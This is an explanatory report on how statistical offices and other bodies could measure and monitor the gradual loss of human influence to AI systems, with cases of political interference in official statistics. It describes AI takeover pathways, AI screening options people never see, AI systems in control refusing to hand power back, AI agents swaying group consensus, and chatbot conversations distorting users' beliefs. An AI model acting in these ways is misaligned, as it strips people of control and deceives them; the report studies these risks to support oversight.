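# Institutions That Could Monitor Human Influence Over AI-Run Systems

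## What a monitor of human influence would measure, and how to judge one

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps of AI adoption, without a sudden takeover. Human influence is the degree to which people's choices, rather than AI systems acting without them, determine what an organisation, market or state does. A bank gives up a little of this influence when it lets software approve small loans, as does a ministry when it lets a model draft its replies to the public. Each step may be sensible and seem minor, but the worry is about the total loss, which people can see only if someone tracks it for years.

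A monitor is an institution that regularly measures something and publicly reports the results. Inflation, public debt and greenhouse gas emissions all have monitors. Candidates for monitoring human influence over AI-run systems include statistical offices, public auditors and university research groups. Governments could give the job to one body or divide it among several, but either way, those responsible would first need to know what to measure.

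### Why people could lose influence without anyone taking it

The fullest statement of the problem is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people control them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. A firm needs workers, and a state needs taxpayers and officials, so an institution that neglects people for long damages itself. AI weakens that dependence by offering a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role, including labour, decision making, art and companionship. In their example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

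This can happen without anyone intending it, because organisations that replace people outcompete those that keep them in costly roles. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to protect in others. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which workers would otherwise have used to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and could plausibly end in human extinction. They think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not prevent this.

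The premise that present-day societies serve people well enough for corrective feedback to work deserves more doubt than it usually gets. The forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the gradual disempowerment argument assumes this, and that if the assumption is wrong, everything built on it must be re-examined. This matters for a monitor because an index that starts at 100 in 2026 treats the present as the standard, although many people already have little say in the institutions that govern them. Such an index could still show a decline, but it could not show how much influence people ought to have.

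Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they look beyond output and employment to the share of major corporate decisions that people make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people. For culture, they would measure the share of widely consumed content produced mainly by AI, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI have become, and changes in how culture passes between people. For politics, they would track the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and AI's role in legal processes, policy making and security forces. They would also test whether democratic mechanisms still change outcomes.

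Some of these measures are much easier to use than others. A research team could already sample popular videos or articles, though it would struggle to establish who or what made them. Legislation grew complicated long before AI, so its length is weak evidence without a comparison. The share of corporate decisions that people make is the most direct of these measures of human influence, but companies keep no standard list of their major decisions, so a monitor would have to define one and persuade or compel firms to fill it in.

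### Counting who can decide

A more exact approach comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking this erosion, and they base theirs on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who, if they agree, settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. In the extreme case it has only one member, whom *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a theoretical paper on combining conflicting beliefs, calls a dictator.

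Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics. The distribution of decisive coalitions describes which groups have the power to decide. The size of minimal coalitions is the number of members needed to make a decision. The composition of these coalitions is their mix of people and AI systems.

Suppose a committee of five decides by simple majority. Any three members can carry a vote, and there are ten ways to choose three from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. Adding the five groups of four and the full committee brings the number of decisive coalitions to sixteen. People hold every seat at first. AI systems then take two seats, and later a third.

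| Who holds the seats | Size of minimal coalitions | People only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, the three people can still pass anything they all agree on, and no decision can pass without at least one of them. But nine of the ten minimal coalitions now include an AI system. With three AI members, the AI systems can carry any vote over the objections of both people, who can no longer pass or block anything by themselves. The number of decisive coalitions made up only of people falls from all sixteen with no AI members to one with two and none with three. The size of a minimal coalition stays at three throughout, so a monitor that tracked only size would report no change.

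In other cases, the size of the minimal coalition matters. If the organisation abolishes two of the committee's five seats and people hold the remaining three, the minimal coalition shrinks from three members to two but is still entirely human.

The table also assumes that each AI member votes separately. If one model instead fills all the AI seats and always votes the same way, a pair of AI seats needs the support of only one person to win, and the people can win without the pair only if all three agree. With three seats, the AI bloc wins every vote and is the only minimal coalition left. This matches the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify in their model, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. A monitor would therefore need to record which model occupies each seat as well as how many seats AI systems hold.

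Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three pathways to that end state. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions, as when the organisation abolishes seats. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the deciding group, as in the table. In AI agenda control, the group stays the same, but AI systems shape the options it considers. For example, a committee of five people might pick a contractor from four bids that an AI system shortlisted from two hundred. All ten of the committee's minimal coalitions consist of people, but the system has already rejected 196 of the bids. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this pathway the most subtle of the three because people would not even know about the options it removed. The formal model can capture agenda control only if the analyst counts the screening system as a participant. A system that could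 reject all the bids but one would then be a decisive coalition by itself.

Since no single change looks catastrophic, Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations and governments to track the human composition of decisive coalitions over time and across domains. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux names simpler trends to watch: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI system has authority over. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model is likely to affect human decision making.

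Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision making if they had to, which would mean keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. Boudreaux gives RAND three reasons why they might fail: AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected processes might cost too much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly defines permanent disempowerment as both the loss of meaningful influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. A hospital whose doctors follow software but could manage without it is better able to restore human decision making than one whose doctors have let their skills lapse, even if the two hospitals make the same decisions this year.

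Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision processes. The metrics clearly suit boards, courts and committees, where the members and the voting rule are known. A housing market has no set members or voting rule, so anyone applying the model there would have to invent them. Even on a committee, votes are only part of influence, and a seat count would not measure how members sway one another. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents joined groups of people and could pull the group's consensus towards their own position. Participants were less willing to adopt an expression if they believed an AI had produced it, and more willing if it was close to what the group already favoured. Less capable models, which could not keep a consistent position from round to round, had a weaker pull.

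### Why adoption figures are not enough

The most plentiful data on AI measure adoption, such as official surveys of AI use, company sales and counts of users. Adoption can rise without people losing influence. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives an example from programming. If everyone used AI to write all their code, people would not necessarily have lost anything important, and many would be glad of the help. Whether they had lost influence would depend largely on who chose what to build and whether that person could have refused the result.

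Data from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, show how much measures of adoption and influence can differ. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports one measure of adoption: the share of software projects on GitHub with coding-agent activity, which more than doubled after late 2025. The company also analysed about 400,000 sessions with its own coding agent and attributed each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Repeating this analysis each year would come much closer to measuring influence. The evidence is limited, however, because the company was studying its own product, a model did the classifying, and the analysis left out non-interactive use, where people probably decide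 least.

Handing over a task or losing a skill does not necessarily reduce a person's influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a traveller who forgets how to navigate by the stars and uses GPS instead. They define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it leaves someone with false beliefs, value judgements that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest but is short of time might let an AI system write their public comment. If the comment misstates their view, they lose influence over the outcome without losing any skill.

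Formal authority can be as misleading a measure of influence as adoption. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined the entry in a public algorithm register for Avola, a system that advises caseworkers on benefits. According to the entry, Avola makes no automatic decisions and the caseworker has the final say. A civil-society worker in the study pointed out that such an entry cannot show whether caseworkers are short of time, or whether they have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check when they disagree with Avola but not when they agree. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system and neglects the people affected by the decision. Restoring a caseworker's discretion might not give a benefits claimant any more influence.

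A monitor can look past the formal description by counting how often people reject the system's recommendations. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, includes the frequency of documented rejections in its scale for human oversight because it helps to show whether the oversight is merely nominal. Results vary widely between settings. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision making, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases, and several other studies that found frequent overrides.

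An override rate is still hard to interpret alone. Caseworkers may accept every recommendation because they dare not object, or because the recommendations are good. A high rate shows that people are exercising influence, but not that they use it well; *Man and machine* cites research on sentencing in which a defendant's race and employment predicted departures from the algorithm's advice. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests a more direct check, which is to send reviewers cases they ought to reject and see whether they do. A reply to that post cautions that reviewers may spot the error and still do nothing, for fear of liability or because their institution responds slowly.

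Asking people whether they feel in control may give misleading results, even if it seems simpler than other measures. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants consistently linked their use of AI to a greater ability to shape their own lives. They rarely felt more able to shape society, and a German participant said of AI's wider effects, "I can't stop it." The sample was small and consisted of committed users. Still, a national survey that asked only about personal control could show rising confidence while people were collectively losing control.

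User satisfaction has the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The most common severe problem they measured was the potential to distort a user's beliefs, which was severe in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The study covers individuals in single conversations, so it cannot show who controls a firm or a ministry.

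A usable set of measures would cover who can make decisions, who sets the options, how often people say no to an AI system, and whether they could take a task back from it. Much of this evidence is in the internal records of companies and public agencies, some of which have reasons not to share it. For the measures to be of much use, a monitor would need to be able to obtain the data and publish the results.

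### Four tests for a monitor

Four tests help show whether an institution could do this work. One is independence, the monitor's protection from those it reports on. This protection comes from the rules on appointments and removal, the monitor's budget and its control over publication. A government can weaken a monitor without changing its legal status by keeping its top post vacant or cutting its funds.

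A monitor's mandate is what it is formally responsible for examining. This test matters more for human influence than for most subjects, because people may lose influence over systems that work well by every other standard. A body responsible for tracking AI accidents or productivity could do its job properly for a decade and never have reason to ask who was making the decisions.

Data powers give a monitor the legal right to obtain information that firms or public bodies would not volunteer, such as override records, the time staff have for each case, and which model was behind a decision. Without these powers, a monitor depends on voluntary disclosure, which companies can end as soon as the figures become embarrassing.

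Link to action covers any rule or practice that makes someone respond to a monitor's findings. One form is a duty to respond, which legally requires a government to answer a report, usually by a deadline. Another is a "comply or explain" rule, which requires whoever receives a recommendation to follow it or give reasons for refusing. Even a binding duty can fail if ministers reply on time but change nothing.

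## National statistical offices

National statistical offices compile most official statistics, including inflation and unemployment figures, under professional standards meant to keep them free of political influence. They can ask thousands of firms the same question for decades, and the law requires firms to answer some surveys. Several offices already survey firms about AI, but almost all their questions are about whether firms use it rather than who makes the decisions.

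### What the offices ask firms

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and splits the sample into six panels. A different panel of about 200,000 receives the questionnaire every two weeks, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks. The sample includes employers of all sizes but leaves out farms, investment funds, the central bank and all of public administration, so the survey provides no information about AI in government.

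Since September 2023 the Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, but it has changed the wording of the question twice. It first asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this phrase did not cover simple tasks like drafting emails. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions". The second change followed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found that from October 19, 2026, the Bureau was asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

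| When the Bureau asked | What it asked about | Share of firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
| November 2025 to mid-October 2026 | AI in any business function | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| From October 19, 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The figures for the first wording come from *AI and Employment* by the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), and the rest come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

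The first change had a large effect that differed by industry. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, calculates that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing when the new wording was introduced. A federal shutdown had just interrupted the survey for six weeks, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of the wording from real growth. Joining the two series would show a sudden rise in AI use in late 2025 that mostly did not happen.

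The change to "Super Intelligence" barely moved the share of firms answering yes. However, IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of firms unsure whether they use AI rose to 13.9%. According to Allen, that share was about 10% to 11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. Whatever its effect on the numbers, the episode matters for independence because the President altered an official question without having to dismiss a statistician or falsify a figure.

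National offices in the European Union survey firms with at least ten employees each year about their use of technology, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates the survey. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of these firms used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. National shares that year ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. Firms pick from a list of technologies, and in the Irish statistical office's results, CSO's *Artificial Intelligence*, one item covers both automating workflows and assisting in decisions. A firm whose software forwards invoices could therefore give the same answer as one whose software ranks job applicants.

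The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses a similar list in its Business Insights and Conditions Survey, which it sends to about 39,000 firms every two weeks. The share of firms using AI rose from 9% in September 2023 to 23% two years later.

None of these percentages measures how much of the economy uses AI, because each firm counts once regardless of size. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. Surveys outside the statistical offices often give higher figures. Allen cites one in which 41% of the US workforce used generative AI at work and another in which 78% worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. The weighted figures are more useful for monitoring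 human influence, since a national bank's decisions affect far more people than a corner shop's.

### Two lenders with the same answers

Suppose one lender uses AI to write and send the payment reminders that a clerk used to write. A second lender uses it to approve or reject loans, which a loan officer used to do. Both would tell the Census Bureau that they use AI in a business function.

The longer set of AI questions in the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) might not separate the two lenders either. The questionnaire lists fifteen business functions and asks whether AI performed any task that an employee used to do. Both lenders could tick the provision of services, and both would say that AI had taken over a task. Each could answer "a small number" when asked how many. A new lender that never employed a loan officer might not report a replaced task at all.

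The original wording came closer to making the distinction, because the first lender might have answered no and the second yes. The broader question gave the Bureau a fuller count of AI users but less information about how much the AI mattered to each business.

The longer questionnaire has the same limitation. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI relied on it only to augment tasks. But an AI system that recommends a decision on every loan application could count as augmenting the loan officer's work, even if the officer never disagrees with it.

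A short survey module could distinguish between the two lenders. Its questions would cover one type of decision at a time, such as approving loans, hiring staff or setting prices. They would refer to "software" instead of AI, so that respondents would not need to know what counts as AI and changes in official vocabulary would not break the time series.

1. About how many decisions of this type did the business make last month?
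2. Who usually proposed the outcome? *Staff / software, with staff able to see every option / software, with staff seeing only the options it selected / do not know*
3. Out of every 100 decisions, how many took effect before an employee had looked at the case?
4. When an employee reviewed the software's proposal, how many times in 100 did the employee choose something else?
5. Who can reverse a decision after it takes effect? *The employee handling the case / only a senior manager or committee / only the software supplier / nobody.* How many did they reverse last month?
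6. If the software stopped working tomorrow, how soon could staff take over these decisions? *The same day / within a month / later than that / not at all*

The table compares possible answers from the two lenders, with invented figures for the second.

| Question | Lender using AI for reminders | Lender using AI for loan decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in any business function? | Yes | Yes |
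| Tasks AI took over from employees | A small number | A small number |
| Who proposes the outcome of a loan application? | Staff | Software |
| Decisions that took effect before an employee looked | 0 in 100 | 95 in 100 |
| Who can reverse a decision? | The loan officer | Only a senior manager |
| How soon could staff take over? | They already decide | Later than a month |

Statistical offices could ask firms who makes decisions, as the Census Bureau has done before. Its Management and Organizational Practices Survey has asked manufacturers whether the plant or headquarters decides on hiring. Jarmin's *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* lists it as one of three surveys with AI content. UK financial regulators also ask firms about automated decisions.

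Getting truthful answers would be harder. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, so an EU lender has a reason to say that its staff make the decisions. The module therefore asks for counts, which a firm can take from its records and a statistical office could check. Some respondents will also not know what their software does. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026) points out that workers may not know they are using AI when it is built into specialised software.

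The Census Bureau is already revising its questionnaire. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) describes a plan from September to move three AI questions into the regular survey. They cover generative AI use, AI's effect on the total number of employees and its effect on new employees, but not who makes decisions. The Bureau is also considering other AI topics. Any substantive change, such as adding a question about human influence, needs a 30-day public comment period and approval from the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the Executive Office of the President.

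### What the offices can compel

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is voluntary, so a lender that did not want to discuss its loan software could ignore it. The Bureau's Annual Business Survey is compulsory and has 230,000 respondents, who need an average of an hour and 17 minutes to complete it (Census Bureau, 2026). The module would produce better evidence in the compulsory survey, though a yearly survey would pick up changes more slowly.

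Confidentiality limits what either survey could reveal. US law lets the Bureau use the answers only to produce statistics and forbids it to publish them in a way that could identify a business. The public could learn that software decides most loan applications, but not at which banks. This protection probably makes firms more candid, but it also means a statistical office could not warn customers or a regulator about a particular lender.

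Offices can reduce their dependence on surveys by using administrative records, which public bodies collect for other purposes. Tax and payroll records show how many people a firm employs and what it pays them, but they do not record who approved a loan. An office would need the firm's own decision logs or usage data from the software supplier to find that out.

EU law now provides a possible route to such data. Regulation 2024/3018, which amended the main EU statistics law in 2024, allows national offices and Eurostat to request privately held data free of charge if the data are necessary for European statistics and cannot be obtained in other ways, or if using them would greatly reduce the burden on businesses. However, governments and EU institutions would first have to make human influence over decisions a subject of European statistics.

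The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 gives the ONS broader access, letting it require public authorities outside central government, and larger businesses, to supply information it needs for its work. A central government department can refuse, but the ONS can then put the request and the reply before Parliament. In principle, the ONS could use these powers to ask a local council how often its staff reject a benefits system's advice. The US business survey could not collect this information because it excludes government. But the AI questions in the ONS business survey remain voluntary.

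### Low response and slow revision

Legal powers do little to help an office that relies on voluntary surveys most recipients ignore. In late 2025 the US business survey received about 20,000 replies from each panel of 200,000. By Allen's figures, only 2.2% of replies, or about 440, came from firms with at least 250 employees. Those firms were spread across the whole economy, so very few would be large lenders.

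The Bureau adjusts its results for differences in response by state, sector and size, but it puts every employer with 20 or more workers in a single size class. Much smaller firms can therefore stand in for a large bank that does not reply. A bank that replies may still be missing from the finance figures, because the Bureau leaves businesses that operate in more than one sector out of its sector totals. The Bureau also replaces the whole sample each year, so it cannot follow a single bank as the bank hands over more of its decisions. This may be the survey's most serious weakness for detecting a gradual loss of influence inside particular firms.

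Low response rates can damage even a central statistic. In the UK, the response rate for the Labour Force Survey, the household survey that produces the unemployment rate, fell to about 17% in 2023. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) suspended the survey's estimates that October, so the Bank of England had to set interest rates with less reliable information about jobs. In a 2025 review, Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, attributed most of the problems with the ONS's economic statistics to the office's own performance. He found that its interest in new projects had distracted it from less exciting core work, and that senior managers were reluctant to hear bad news. A module on AI would be another new project, and an office that cannot maintain its unemployment figures might have to refuse it.

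Statistical offices are also short of money. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting consumer prices in three cities because it lacked the resources. A new module would have to compete with such basic work for staff and funds.

Industry classifications also change slowly. The Census Bureau's June 2026 methodology still uses the 2017 North American industry codes to define the business survey's coverage. The Census Project's *FRN on Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) describes another major survey that was still preparing to move from the 2017 codes to the 2022 ones. Keeping old categories makes years easier to compare, but the codes group firms by what they produce, so a bank with hundreds of loan officers and a bank where software approves every loan belong to the same industry.

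### Proposals to make employers report AI job losses

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of it. The department would publish the results. The Senate referred the bill to its labour committee, and it will lapse unless Congress enacts it before the current term ends in January 2027. New York State already has a narrower rule. Since March 2025 it has asked employers, on the form they use to announce mass layoffs, whether automation contributed.

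These measures would improve on voluntary surveys because firms could not decline to answer, but employers would still choose which cause to report for each layoff. A company that feared criticism could blame falling sales, while one that wanted to impress investors could attribute cuts to AI that it would have made anyway.

Job losses are also a poor measure of human influence. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26 reported that AI had not changed their total employment. A bank that kept every loan officer but let software decide every application could truthfully report the same.

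## Political interference with statistical agencies

Voters and lenders judge governments partly by official statistics, so ministers have reasons to interfere with the offices that produce them. Since 2007, statisticians in Argentina, Greece and the United States have lost their jobs or faced trial over inflation, deficit and employment figures that embarrassed people in power. Those measures are all much older and better defined than any measure of human influence.

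### Argentina's false inflation figures

Argentina's annual inflation rose above 12% in 2006 despite subsidies and price controls. According to *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, slides by the economist Alberto Cavallo (2021), the government tried to find out which shops the national statistics institute, INDEC, sampled for its price index. In January 2007 it took direct control of INDEC and fired the people responsible for the index. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30%.

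Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, checked official inflation figures against prices the government did not control. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded daily prices from the websites of large supermarkets in Argentina and four other Latin American countries. He combined them using official category weights where he could, and compared the results with official inflation for the same categories.

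| Country | Average annual inflation, online prices | Average annual inflation, official |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

Online and official inflation rates were close in Brazil and Colombia, so the online method probably did not cause Argentina's gap. The gap remained when Cavallo used a second supermarket, counted only goods under price controls, or copied INDEC's own basket of basic foods. He could reproduce the official series quite well by taking a third of the online inflation rate. He concluded that the government was probably altering the total at the end of the calculation, a step only a handful of people saw, rather than the thousands of individual prices.

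The false index distorted other statistics too. When Cavallo recalculated Argentina's poverty rate with online prices, it rose from 9.9% to 25.9%.

The government dismissed private estimates as unrepresentative and then tried to stop them. In February 2011 it sent several economists letters imposing large fines and threatening jail if they kept publishing. Most complied. Seven provincial governments, which relied on federal money, announced they would stop publishing their own inflation figures.

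Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) must supply it with accurate data. In July 2011, its board considered a report on Argentina's figures (IMF, 2011), more than four years after the takeover of INDEC. On February 1, 2013, the IMF censured Argentina for failing to correct the figures (IMF, 2013). Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data* notes that the fund had never censured a member before and that Argentina could eventually lose its voting rights. That December, the IMF instead set a new timetable, which ran to February 2015 according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina's deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF*. Cavallo's slides date the deception from 2007 to 2015, the year Argentina elected a new president.

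### Greece's prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Andreas Georgiou, an economist from the IMF, became president of the Greek statistical office, ELSTAT, in August 2010, after Greece's earlier deficit figures had proved badly wrong. That November he sent Eurostat a revised 2009 deficit of 15.4% of GDP (bankingnews.gr, *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα*, 2026), up from the 13.6% estimated in April.

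From 2011 Andreas Georgiou, who headed Greece's statistical agency, ELSTAT, faced several criminal charges. The Economist's *The hounding of Greece's former statistics chief is disturbing* reports that one charge accused him of inflating the deficit and so forcing Greece to seek a bailout, causing alleged damages of €171 billion. Greece requested its first bailout before he took office, which makes this charge hard to believe. Even so, courts annulled his acquittals and the case continued until he was acquitted for a third time in 2019, according to Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*.

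A separate charge of breach of duty lasted longer. Georgiou had sent Eurostat the deficit figures without first putting them to ELSTAT's seven-member board. An Athens court acquitted him in December 2016, but the prosecutor appealed. In August 2017 the Athens Court of Appeal convicted him and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. The appeal court reasoned that Greek law made ELSTAT as a body responsible for the statistics and that Georgiou had usurped the board's powers, as quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Georgiou v. Greece* (2023).

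Georgiou relied on the European Statistics Code of Practice, which gives the heads of national offices "sole responsibility" for methods and for the content and timing of releases. This rule matters because if a board could vote on a deficit figure, its members could bargain over it, and a government that controlled the board could block it.

Greece's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in June 2018 without mentioning his request that it ask the EU's Court of Justice what the code meant. On March 14, 2023, the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that this omission had violated his right to a fair hearing. It did not decide whether the code entitled him to act alone, but it said that Greece should reopen the case if he asked. The International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) reported that the Supreme Court later agreed to do so. The Supreme Court annulled the conviction in September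 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026).

He had also lost a case in 2017 for "simple slander", which Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, describes as making true statements that damage someone's reputation. The Supreme Court annulled the appeal court's decision in that case in May 2023.

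### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 (Fortune, 2025). President Donald Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He called the numbers "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad" (quoted in EPI's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*).

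The Bureau of Labor Statistics routinely revises its job estimates as more employers reply. According to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before release. Commissioner Erika McEntarfer was in the second year of a four-year term.

The Reuters report *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) covers the following year. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the bureau until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on August 7, 2026. Matsumoto had worked at the bureau since 2015. Hours before the vote, the bureau published its largest downward revisions since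 those that led to McEntarfer's firing. Mutikani reports no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data, and the bureau had published job losses for several months in 2025 and 2026.

The bureau nevertheless produced fewer statistics. It lost many experienced staff in 2025, and by the start of 2026 more than a third of its senior posts were estimated to be vacant. It stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes for lack of resources. A 43-day government shutdown prevented it from collecting household data for October 2025, so it could not publish an unemployment rate for that month, the first such gap in its history.

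### The means of interference

Removing people is the most visible way to interfere with a statistical agency, but the effect depends on whom the government removes. After Argentina's government fired the staff who calculated the price index, the index became false. When Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the career staff kept producing accurate figures. Protecting the jobs of an agency's technical staff may therefore matter more to accuracy than protecting its head. For that reason, the Trump administration's newer plan to reclassify about 50,000 federal employees and remove their job protections is worrying. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner of the bureau, told Reuters that she fears it will include people at the statistical agencies.

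Prosecution is slower than dismissal, and officials can face it even after they have left office. Georgiou's term ended in 2015, but his conviction stood until 2026. Any statistician who might succeed him had to consider that publishing honest figures could lead to prosecution.

Definitions can change without anyone being dismissed, as the new wording of the Census Bureau's AI question showed. A government can also keep an old definition after its statisticians want to replace it. In early 2026 Argentina's government postponed an updated price index, and Marco Lavagna, the head of the statistics agency INDEC, left. In September the government's spokesman accepted that the method needed updating but ruled out a change because an election year was approaching, according to Ámbito's *INDEC*. The cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, has since defended the existing index as robust and consistent with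 international standards, according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026).

The postponement has had a far smaller effect than the earlier falsification. A private estimate in El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* put inflation since December 2023 at 344.3% under the new method, 15.5 percentage points higher than under the old one. Prices would therefore be about 4% higher than the official index shows. Cavallo's figures for March 2011 imply a difference of nearly 50%.

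Budget cuts are harder to interpret, because agencies also lose money for ordinary reasons. Reuters notes that both Democratic and Republican administrations underfunded the Bureau of Labor Statistics for years, so the missing producer price indexes are poor evidence of retaliation. The motive is sometimes easier to see, as when Hungary's government cut its fiscal council's funding after the council criticised the government's budget.

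Ending a statistical series does lasting damage, whatever the motive. Economists can correct a false figure later if the underlying records survive, but nobody can go back and survey households as they were in October 2025. Such gaps would especially harm an institution that monitors gradual change.

### How the safeguards performed

Fixed terms had mixed results. Georgiou served all five years of his term, even though the criminal case against him began in the second year. McEntarfer served less than two of her four years, because US law lets the president remove the commissioner early without giving a reason. A rule that allowed removal only for cause would have required Trump to produce evidence of manipulation, and there was none. But the case against Georgiou suggests that determined opponents may be able to find a cause.

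In the United States, the release calendar kept reports on schedule while the bureau had data to publish. The weak jobs report of August 2026 came out on the day of Matsumoto's confirmation vote, when a political appointee might have preferred to delay it. The calendar could not keep reports on schedule during the shutdown, and in Argentina a calendar did not stop INDEC from publishing false numbers every month.

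Published methods and outside replication exposed the deception in Argentina. Cavallo could rebuild the basic food index because INDEC had documented its products and their weights. But replication failed wherever the government had power over the people doing it, as it did over the private economists and the provinces. Even where replication succeeded, years passed before anyone corrected the false figures. Outside series exist again today. Jueguen (2026), in *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%*, reports that official inflation for July was well below the city of Buenos Aires's own figure. Such a gap justifies questions but does not prove manipulation, because the two indexes can differ in coverage.

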